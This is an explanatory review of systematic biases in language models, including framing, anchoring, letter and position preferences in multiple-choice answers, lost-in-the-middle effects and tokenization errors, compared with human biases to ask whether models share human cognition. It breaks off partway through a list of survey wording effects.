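# Biases in language models with no human counterpart as evidence against shared cognition

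## Why errors are used to compare minds

Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write text of their own. They make many of the mistakes that psychologists have documented in people. For instance, a model may favour a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two figures mean the same thing. Psychologists call this the framing effect. It is a bias, which here means a systematic shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant to the question, whether or not prejudice is involved. Models also make systematic errors that people do not seem to make, such as favouring an answer because it is labelled "A". Researchers disagree about what this mixture of errors implies for the idea that models think as people do.

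The evidence on humanlike errors is extensive. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers eight biases in 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the source of the treatment example, scored 32 biases by comparing answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, one version asks for a level of allocation, and the other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled from −1 to 1, and is positive when answers shift in the expected direction.

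In a 2023 exchange on an internet forum, Jacob Cannell took such biases as one sign among several that language models are "extremely human, not alien at all". Cannell argued that models and brains develop similar internal functions because they learn from basically the same data with similar training objectives. A critic, dxu, replied that the same argument would apply to an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which weighs every program that could have produced its data and favours the short ones. This predictor could also learn from the same world by predicting what comes next, yet nobody would conclude that it works like a brain inside. To show that models think like people, dxu argued, one has to examine their internal representations and find human ones. Cannell answered that the ideal predictor would in effect recreate human minds, because it would simulate the people behind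 the data. dxu thought this only confirmed the difference, since people do not understand one another by running exact simulations.

Cannell saw some hope for alignment because text written by people carries some of their plans and value judgments, training on it can pass these on to varying degrees, and developers control the training data. But Cannell did not infer that humanlike models are safe. People are not aligned with one another by default, in the sense of wanting compatible things, and two agents with the same picture of the world might still kill each other if their goals differ.

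Philosophers have drawn a more cautious conclusion from shared biases. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises arguments that would debunk all talk of minds in language models, treats the replication of human biases as evidence for "at least functionally similar heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that do the same job. It also points out that people make systematic errors too, and that nobody takes those as proof that people have no cognition. A strange error might therefore be a sign of an unfamiliar way of thinking, without settling whether the system thinks at all.

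### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Software cuts the text into these tokens, each a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the model handles each one as a single unit. The cuts depend on which characters commonly occur together. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) point out in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that common numbers such as "100" and "99" are single tokens, while a longer number is a sequence of tokens.

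Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until these probabilities fit a huge body of mostly human text. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using worked examples, ratings from people or other models, and tasks with checkable answers.

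To write an answer, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher settings it draws at random, so the same question can get different answers. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, used this variation by running 100 separate sessions per model and condition at a temperature of 0.7 and treating each session as if it were one participant in a psychology experiment. Many models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

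Sampled answers hide part of what the model computed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another, it answers "yes" both times at temperature zero, yet the wording has moved it a good deal. Researchers therefore often read the probabilities directly. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Since such products quickly become tiny, it is convenient to add logarithms:

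$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

This log-probability measures the model's unstated preferences, which can differ from its stated ones. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with public weights. One of its measures is the chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. People scored 0.714. The models scored 0.573 when they stated their confidence in words, but did about as well as people when confidence was taken from their token probabilities.

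A test also has to specify whether it concerns facts in a model's weights or facts in its prompt, because a model can handle a fact well in one place and badly in the other. Facts in the weights were left there by training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Researchers found an internal step that represented Dallas being in Texas and a separate one for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the "Texas" step with "California", the answer changed to Sacramento. Other facts are only in the prompt, the text in front of the model at that moment. Yechiam and Tarabeih's sessions included facts about two nonexistent currencies, and each new session began with no trace of the last.

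### Why a right answer reveals little about process

Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path in the model computes a rough total while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A pupil who carries the 1 gives the same answer and the same explanation, so an observer could not tell from either that the calculations differ. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the same worry about psychological tests in general, because a model that passes a test of social reasoning may be retrieving similar examples from its training text.

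In the 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, but his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the answer. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one mapping problem, meaning that several cognitive processes can generate any one behaviour. Success-testing has this problem because it checks only whether an animal or machine can solve a task. They propose looking instead for signatures, which are patterns of errors, biases and limits that point to a particular process. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, had earlier argued that signatures could show whether a human and an animal "truly think in the same way or not".

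Errors are useful for comparing minds because two methods give different answers only on problems that at least one of them gets wrong. A good experiment constructs such problems.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, did this with six kea, a parrot from New Zealand. Each bird watched an experimenter take one counter from each of two jars, keeping each counter hidden in a closed hand, and then chose a hand. Some counters earned a reward and others were worthless. A bird might follow any of three rules: choose the jar with the most rewarding counters, avoid the jar with the most worthless ones, or choose the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding ones. The table gives the choice each rule predicts.

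| Jar 1 against jar 2 (rewarding / worthless) | Most rewarding | Avoid most worthless | Compare proportions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100/20 against 20/100 | Jar 1 | Jar 1 | Jar 1 |
| 20/100 against 20/4 | No preference | Jar 2 | Jar 2 |
| 57/63 against 3/63 | Jar 1 | No preference | Jar 1 |

Success on 100/20 against 20/100 (rewarding/worthless counters) is uninformative because every candidate rule leads to it. Only a bird that compares proportions should do well on all the pairs. Within their first 20 trials, four of the six kea beat chance on 20/100 against 20/4, and all six did so on 57/63 against 3/63. Human infants and chimpanzees also compare proportions. Capuchin monkeys fail the 57/63 comparison, which suggests that they only avoid worthless counters. Scores on the easiest pair alone would not have shown this difference between capuchins and kea.

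The sample is small, and the birds had extra practice between conditions, though Bastos and Taylor argue that this would only have reinforced whatever rule a bird was already using. In *Addendum* (2020), they report that a counter's colour may have been visible between the experimenter's fingers in ten of the 432 trials they could check, and they corrected the data for this.

A signature can also be a consistent weakness. Pigeons that judge which of two numbers is larger are slower and less accurate when the numbers are close together. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, take this as a sign that pigeons represent numbers in order along a scale, since a bird that had memorised separate pairs should find close numbers no harder than distant ones. The classic AI example comes from image recognition, where networks that named objects in photographs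 as accurately as people failed on images with changes too slight for any human to see. According to Voudouris and colleagues, those failures exposed a reliance on superficial features such as texture, which years of high scores had not revealed.

Failures also need careful interpretation, because a system's competence (what it can do under suitable conditions) may exceed its performance on a given test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to prompt format and tokenization.

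### Three explanations of a shared error

Language models, unlike kea, have been trained on text about infants, so a humanlike signature is harder to interpret in a model than in a parrot. When a model shows a human bias, there are at least three possible explanations.

Shared cognition is the hypothesis that the model's judgments come from processes organised like human ones, so the bias has the same source in both. Cannell defended this hypothesis. Text imitation is the hypothesis that the model shows the bias because its training text records it, either in the writers' own behaviour or in psychologists' descriptions of the bias. Independent arrival is the hypothesis that the model and humans face a similar problem and independently reach a similar solution, with a similar side effect. Cannell drew on more than one of these ideas, arguing that physics leaves few efficient solutions, which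 supports independent arrival, and also that training on human text distils human minds into the model.

Yechiam and Tarabeih showed how literally language models can imitate human preferences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one, and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people prefer Tenits as a currency, because 12 Tenits are worth more than 11 Tanas. The models still leaned towards Tenits in their own choices.

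Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Psychologists express it as a number, λ; at λ = 2, a loss of $5 weighs as much as a gain of $10. They showed the models the abstract of one of three scientific reviews, which estimated λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then offered them coin-toss gambles. The models' choices showed more loss aversion when the abstract reported a higher λ, even though the reviews describe loss aversion as a bias. This is good evidence that models can pick up a bias from a description of it, but weaker evidence about where their everyday biases come from, because the models copied from the prompt, whereas text imitation is a claim about training. The prompt also included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying was compliance with that instruction.

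Itzhak and colleagues tested whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and swapped the example sets that developers had used to fine-tune each of them into an assistant. If the biases came from those examples, they should have moved with them. Instead, they mostly stayed with the pretrained model, and the same held for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. This places the main source of the biases in pretraining, which contains most of the human text, as we would expect if they come from imitating text. But a model could also develop humanlike processes or encounter humanlike problems during pretraining. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of data and design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data.

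Checking whether a model's biases respond to circumstances as people's do can help distinguish shared cognition from imitation. Mental load, such as having to keep other things in mind, changes the strength of some human biases. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested whether models reproduce those changes. Models told to act like humans reproduced the biases accurately, but in most cases they did not reproduce how the biases vary with load. Prompts that explicitly mentioned cognitive biases brought some models closer to the human pattern. This looks more like knowledge of human behavior than an effect of mental strain. However, a task that burdens human memory may not burden a model, and without that burden even a humanlike process would not be expected to change.

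The best evidence that models can arrive at human-like errors independently comes from models that had no human prose to copy. When people learn a list, they recall the beginning and the end better than the middle. Language models with long prompts show a similar weakness, known as "lost in the middle". Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns. One task was to reproduce the whole list in any order, and another was to reproduce only the last one to seven items. Models trained on the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while models trained on the last items were better at the end. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their recall showed the human U-shape, high at both ends and low in the middle. A Llama model with a billion parameters recalled nearly everything, but it too started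 from either end.

No one had shown these models a sentence about human memory, so imitation cannot explain the curve. Part of the explanation is the task. Recent information is more likely to be needed again, so it makes sense to favour it, and theorists of human memory offer a similar account of people. Another part is specific to the models' architecture. GPT-2 processes a list in one direction, so each item draws only on earlier ones. An older kind of network with the same restriction also favoured the beginning, while T5, which takes in the whole list at once, did not. In GPT-2 and Llama, much of this preference depended on "attention sinks", opening tokens that draw a large share of the model's internal attention whatever they mean. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted these, the models no longer favoured the beginning.

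The hypotheses differ most clearly in what they predict about errors that people do not make. If models share human cognition, such errors should be rare, or should at least arise at the edges of the system, such as where software cuts text into tokens, and leave the central processes unaffected. The text imitation hypothesis sets no such limit, since a model that has learned to reproduce human judgments by inhuman means could fail in many unfamiliar ways on cases its training text does not cover. Independent arrival predicts that models will resemble people where the demands of the task mostly determine behavior and differ from them where the underlying machinery does. The weight of any single error as evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one hypothesis than under the others.

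### How closely a model's bias matches a human one

"People don't do that" covers several different situations. A model's bias can stand in any of these relations to human ones:

- Absent in people: models have failed at long sums such as 100100100 + 999999 because of how tokenization groups the digits, and Voudouris and colleagues note that accuracy rises greatly once researchers minimise that problem.
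- Partly matched in people: both people and models lose the middle of a list, but in the models Salvatore and colleagues trained, the advantage of the beginning depended on one-way processing and attention sinks.
- Shared but larger: in the Stroop task, where one has to name a colour and ignore a conflicting colour word, Hou and colleagues found that conflict adds 5.1 percentage points of error in people and 37.1 in models.

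A bias can run in the same direction in people and models and still match only partly. Hou and colleagues also used the 2-back task, in which participants see a series of letters and report a match when the current letter is the same as the one two places back. Some letters are lures, which resemble a match without being one. Both people and models respond "match" to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters, and on that comparison alone the models look human. But models wrongly accept 32.8% of the ordinary letters, while people accept 7.1%. Hou and colleagues conclude that the common lure effect "does not establish a shared mechanism", and the bias is best classed as partly matched. They tested no leading commercial model, and 51 of their 54 models answered without a chain of thought. Only the three that wrote one were better than people at telling matches from lures, so the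 result may reflect quick answers more than what models can do.

A bias that is larger in a model than in people is the hardest result to interpret. The model may be using the same process with weaker control, as a tired or distracted person would, or a different process that happens to err in the same direction. The Stroop comparison is further complicated because the tasks differ. People read a word while looking at the colour of its ink, but the text version replaces the ink with a written colour label, so a model faces a conflict between two words.

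Researchers need evidence from people before they can say that a bias has no human counterpart. Many errors look inhuman only because nobody has given human participants the same questions in the same form. Survey researchers have found that people also respond oddly to the order or labelling of options.

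## Preference for an answer's letter or position

Researchers test language models largely with lettered multiple-choice questions. A model may favour an option because of its letter, which is option-label bias, or because of its place in the list, which is position bias. Ordinary questions can't separate the two, because A always comes first and D last. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from research papers, its system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, C for 12, and A and B for 8 each, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. These counts fit a preference for the letter D just as well as a preference for the end of the list.

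### How to separate letter from position

Suppose a model without any bias would choose the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time. Two invented biases change these rates. Labeling an option A raises its chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, B has no effect, C lowers it by 4 and D lowers it by 8. Listing an option first raises its chance by 6 points, and listing it in any other place lowers it by 2.

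The usual test moves the answer texts around while the letters stay in alphabetical order. This model would choose the right answer 58% of the time at A, 38% at B, 34% at C and 30% at D. The 28-point gap between A and D shows that something besides content matters, but not how much of the gap is due to the letter. Measuring that requires printing the letters out of order, for instance as D, B, C, A.

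| Letter of the right answer | Right answer listed first | Right answer listed last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 58% | 50% |
| D | 38% | 30% |

Changing only the letter, as within a column, shifts how often the model chooses the right answer by 20 points, while changing only the place, as within a row, shifts it by 8. This can be checked by removing the letters. The model should then choose the right answer 46% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes last, the same 8-point gap.

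A tester who only wants to cancel the bias can leave the letters in order and average over the four positions of the text. Here the average of 58, 38, 34 and 30 is 40, the unbiased figure. *PageRecall* similarly asked each question with the texts in three different arrangements and took a majority vote. Accuracy on its development questions rose from 0.854 to 0.902, though only two answers changed. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) instead repeatedly give the model a prompt with no content and record which slots it picks.

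Real biases need not add up so neatly. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, assume that they multiply:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{text})$$

The prior is the model's preference for a letter before it considers the content. It includes any position bias, because the letters always appear in the same order. The other factor is the model's judgment of the text beside that letter. Under this formula, bias affects the answer most when the model is unsure. If the prior favours A over B by two to one, a model undecided between the two texts picks A 67% of the time, while one that favours the text at B by 99 to 1 picks A only 2% of the time.

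### Early evidence for a preference for letters

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Meta's Llama, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they moved every right answer to the same letter. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D. GPT-3.5 scored highest with the right answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%). Llama-30B outscored GPT-3.5 when the right answers were all at A, although GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher than Llama-30B with the original order.

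They then shuffled the letters, and in a separate test removed them. To measure bias, they calculated the model's recall for each letter, which is the share it got right of the questions whose correct answer had that letter. An unbiased model has about the same recall for every letter, so the standard deviation of the recalls indicates the size of the bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Shuffling breaks the link between letter and position, so the bias that remained was mostly option-label bias.

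The results for other models were less clear. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without the letters. Llama-2-70B's bias grew slightly on two of the three question sets, perhaps because its letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out. Both manipulations also have side effects. Shuffled letters make the prompt unusual, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Without letters, a model has to write out or score whole answers, which is a somewhat different task.

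Letter preferences can do more damage when a question has no right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). They reordered the answer texts, kept the letters alphabetical and measured the preference for A on a question with $k$ choices:

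$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{model chooses "A"}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

On average across all orders of the options, an unbiased model would choose A half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, which would give it a score of zero. All the models had a substantial bias toward A, and the bias was strongest in the smaller ones.

Since A always came first, this test could not separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the first position. A further test also randomised the position of A, and the models still favoured it. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged out the effects of order, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer. On average, their answers were no closer to those of the US population than to an even split. GPT-2's raw answers would seem to represent a population with far too many men or women, depending on which answer to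 the question about sex came first.

Both studies relied mainly on the first token of the answer, usually by reading the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. *Look at the Text* (2024) argues that assistants are more robust than this method suggests, because their written answers can differ from what the first-token probabilities imply.

### Do scale and reasoning remove the bias?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on eight newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. The table shows results for six of them on English MMLU. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy when the right answer is at its best letter and its accuracy when the right answer is at its worst.

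| Model | Answers directly | Answers directly after five examples | Reasons first, no examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that both scale and step-by-step reasoning reduce the bias. The evidence for reasoning is stronger. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought and gave no examples, every gap was about 5 points or less. Adding five worked examples narrowed most of these gaps further but widened GPT-5.2's to 8.1 points. They also describe "thinking" models, which write long chains of thought by design, as nearly immune. Scale did not always help, since Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B when both answered directly, despite having about 30 times as many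 parameters.

In other languages, the gap was sometimes large even with reasoning. It was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic, but at most 3.4 for DeepSeek-V4 in all five languages tested.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that explaining their reasoning before choosing strengthened position bias in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It estimated a position coefficient, whose sign gives the direction of the bias. With reasoning, the coefficient rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1, from 0.384 to 1.520 in Ministral 3 and from 0.717 to 2.134 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3-8B it went from 0.305 to −1.141, a stronger bias in the opposite direction.

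Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement. It is more likely that the results differ because the questions do. Reasoning that finds the right answer to an MMLU question leaves the letter prior little influence. When a model is asked for an economic preference, there is no right answer to find, and it may use its chain of thought to rationalise a choice it already favoured because of the order of the options.

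If so, a small gap on an exam is weak evidence that a model has no bias. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a model that answered every question correctly on the US law-school admission test. Such a model necessarily picks each letter exactly as often as that letter is correct, but its preferences could still show up on questions about opinions or tastes.

Position preferences can also appear when a model writes the questions and chooses where to put the right answer. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten language models write four-option questions on school subjects and news articles. On school subjects, Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B and C. Nearly all the models underused D. Telling the models to balance the answers reduced the bias, most of all in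 models built for reasoning.

When Tang and colleagues had the models write the options without letters, the right answers shifted towards first place. The letters had apparently been suppressing a preference for the start of the list. The models also seem to choose the right answer's position early. A simple classifier could predict that position better than chance from a model's internal state while it was still writing the question, before it had written any options. Altering that state in Llama-3.2-3B moved the right answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases.

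### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for a letter preference is that some letters are more often right in the training text. A model that learns to predict the next token would then learn to expect those letters after "Answer:". One source of such an imbalance, described in *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002), is that question writers put the right answer in a central position up to three or four times as often as at an end. Publishers of major exams balance their answer keys to hide this, but uncorrected question banks usually keep the imbalance. Text imitation could therefore explain why Gemini models favour B and C when they write questions, but not why Llama models favour A.

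Zheng and colleagues doubt that letter frequency is the main cause, because Llama models of different sizes were trained on the same data but did not consistently prefer the same letters. Examples in the prompt can also change the preference. Llama-30B avoided C when the prompt had no examples but favoured it when there were five. The 56.9-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B was also measured with five examples, and Li and colleagues note that the right answers in such examples may be spread unevenly across the letters.

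A preference for early positions could come from the network's design. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's representation with a weighted mix of tokens' representations. A rule called the causal mask limits this mix to the token itself and the tokens before it.

Take three tokens, and suppose each divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each of the three. By then, however, the second token is half made up of the first, while the first still contains only itself. When the third token mixes them again in the next layer, the first token's share of it becomes

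$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 61\%$$

The second token's share of the third is 28%, and the third token's share of itself is only 11%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved more generally that in a simplified network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. Many real models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that favours nearby ones, which partly offsets the effect. The theorem gives a reason to expect some preference for the start of a list, but it cannot explain why GPT-3.5 favoured C, or why a preference for A persists when A is moved.

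Post-training could add further preferences. Developers often train assistants to earn high scores from a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human rater. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved right answers between positions A and D and found position bias in all five reward models they tested, with deviations of 2 to 28% across positions. An older model strongly favoured the last option, and each newer one favoured at least one option over the others. They did not test whether assistants pick up these preferences from reward models. Reward models can't be the original source of the A-bias, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found it at similar strength in base models, which have had no such training.

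### The weak middle of long prompts

Models also show a position bias in long prompts, called "lost in the middle." *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026) describes the original experiments by Liu and colleagues. Models answered questions from a collection of documents or looked up entries in a list, and they did worse when the relevant item was in the middle.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the resemblance to the U-shaped curve of human recall may come partly from the task. If someone may need any item on a list, starting from the beginning can be the best way to recall as many items as possible.

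The mechanism behind the curve looks less human. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention sinks in their small models, recall fell across the whole list, and most at the first word. Disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions. Performance on a separate task, recalling the last few items, hardly changed. Human memory has no obvious equivalent of a first token that supports recall of everything after it.

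The usual comparison with human experiments is also a little unfair, because people in those experiments recall a list they can no longer see, while a model still has its prompt available when it answers. People searching through a stack of documents would be a closer match.

The effect is small in recent models, at least in prompts of moderate length, though many real prompts are much longer. Li and colleagues placed the relevant document at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and at most 3.5 for the seven larger models.

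### How people choose from lists

People have position biases too, but the favoured position depends on the setting. Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, reports that people favour the first option on a ballot, options at the beginning and end of a restaurant menu, and middle options on supermarket shelves and in multiple-choice tests. According to research summarised by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) in *GYROval*, survey respondents tend to favour early options when they read them and late options when they hear them, though some researchers consider the first effect negligible in practice.

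Multiple-choice tests are the closest match to the model experiments. Attali and Bar-Hillel's *Guess where* (2003) found that on single questions, both test-writers and test-takers preferred middle positions to the ends by as much as three or four to one. In real four-option tests, about 55% of wrong answers were in the two central positions, compared with 50% for an even spread. That was still enough to make questions easier when the right answer was in the middle. Researchers still debate how strong such effects are, and *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (2023) calls the evidence inconclusive.

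Position bias in models has a partial counterpart in people. A preference for the first option resembles the one people show in written surveys, and Gemini's choice of B and C resembles the habits of human test-writers. But people's preferences change with the setting, while Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects and that different models favoured different options on the same questions.

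A human counterpart to option-label bias is harder to find. In human tests, as in model tests, the middle options are usually also labelled B and C, which confounds letter with position. People's preference for the middle can't come only from letters, since it also appears on supermarket shelves, which have none, but labels have some influence. *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Palmer and Sauer, 2017) found that people avoided the ends of a list less when dashes or shapes replaced the letters or numbers. This suggests that ordered labels strengthen a preference about position, not that people favour A wherever it appears.

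A direct test would give people questions with shuffled letters, as Zheng and colleagues did with models. On the evidence so far, a preference for the letter itself is the part of the bias most likely to be non-human. It is less certain how much of this preference remains in current models, because Li and colleagues always kept the letters in order. When Tang and colleagues removed the letters, the models' preference shifted towards first place, which shows that labels still affected models as recent as Gemini 3 Pro, at least when they were writing questions.

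## Sensitivity to typos, spelling and prompt format

A misspelled word, an extra space or a missing colon can change a model's answer. Many of these effects begin in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

### How one letter changes the input

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *GlitchPatch*. Developers derive an ordered list of merge rules from a body of text. Each rule joins two neighbouring pieces into a larger one. To encode new text, the tokenizer starts from the smallest units and follows the rules in order of priority until none applies.

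Take a toy tokenizer with six rules, and swap two letters in "problem":

| Rule | "problem" | "probelm" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | p · r · o · b · l · e · m | p · r · o · b · e · l · m |
| r + o | p · ro · b · l · e · m | p · ro · b · e · l · m |
| p + ro | pro · b · l · e · m | pro · b · e · l · m |
| l + e | pro · b · le · m | no change |
| b + le | pro · ble · m | no change |
| ble + m | pro · blem | no change |
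| pro + blem | problem | no change |

The model receives "problem" as one token and "probelm" as five. The two inputs share no tokens, although a reader sees the same seven letters with two swapped. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of rules and would probably produce some larger pieces from "probelm", but it would still split the two words differently.

A space can also change a model's answer. In an example from Tang, Qi and colleagues, the model describes a library of icons when given "fort awesome", which is made of ordinary tokens, and a game about building forts when given "fortawesome", which is a single token.

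The way a word is split into tokens can change a model's answer even when every letter stays the same, though it does not always do so, and some models cope well with unusual splits. Tang, Qi and colleagues deleted merge rules that produced troublesome tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. "Infrastructure" was then split into three tokens instead of one, and the model failed tests on the word that it had passed before. Across the vocabulary, 40.7% of the troublesome tokens began to work and 6.5% of the normal ones began to fail.

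### Rare tokens and miscounted letters

Glitch tokens can trigger repetitive, nonsensical or completely unrelated output, according to *GlitchMiner* (2024). The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp". A model learns what a token means by adjusting the numbers attached to it when the token appears in training. Developers build the tokenizer separately, so its vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appear in the model's training data, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*.

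Tang, Qi and colleagues cite reports of glitch tokens in models as recent as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also classify about 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary as glitch tokens, but they include any token that the model can't repeat, can't spell or can't count the letters of, so ordinary miscounting probably accounts for many of them. Splitting the same text into better tokens repaired 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models. Glitch tokens seem to have no human counterpart, because someone who has never seen a word can still copy it letter by letter.

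Letter counting is a less clear case. Models became notorious for counting two r's in "strawberry", which a tokenizer typically splits into "st", "raw" and "berry". These tokens don't directly show how many r's they contain, so a model has to learn that from its training text.

Researchers disagree about how much tokenization explains letter-counting errors. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that even a model that counts perfectly will fail if it can't identify the letters in a token. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and attributes the errors to the counting itself. An example in *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) supports the second view. A model wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly but still counted two r's instead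 of three.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time, but correctly located the letter's first or last occurrence only about 64% of the time. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with counting errors, but letters inside long tokens were harder to locate. Tokenization therefore seems to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

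Newer models work around the problem by spelling words out. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) had models reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes. GPT-4 never succeeded and GPT-5 always did, but across this and a companion spelling task GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 22 for GPT-4. When they limited how much another reasoning model, o4-mini, could reason, its accuracy at restoring text with substituted characters fell from 47% to 20%. Similarly, a person who hears a word may have to spell it out before counting its letters.

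When allowed to write at length, the best models now edit letters almost perfectly. In *PACUTE*, Montalan, Africa and colleagues (2026) asked models to insert, delete, replace and swap letters in Filipino words, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. It scored 83% on dividing words into syllables and finding the stress, compared with an average of about 97% for three native speakers. Montalan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining weakness to gaps in models' knowledge of Filipino, and think tokenization makes the weakness worse.

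Counting the r's in "strawberry" is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents signs that developers trained recent models on that question, and shows ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 making errors on slight variations of it in November 2025. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's, but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026).

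Errors like these arise where text enters or leaves the model, so they are weak evidence against shared cognition. They would be stronger evidence if they affected judgments that have nothing to do with spelling.

### Opinions that change with spelling

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, looked for exactly that. They took opinion questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. In 739 pairs they changed the wording or the options in one of five ways known to shift people's answers:

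- Leading wording, such as "Wouldn't you agree that...", makes people more likely to agree.
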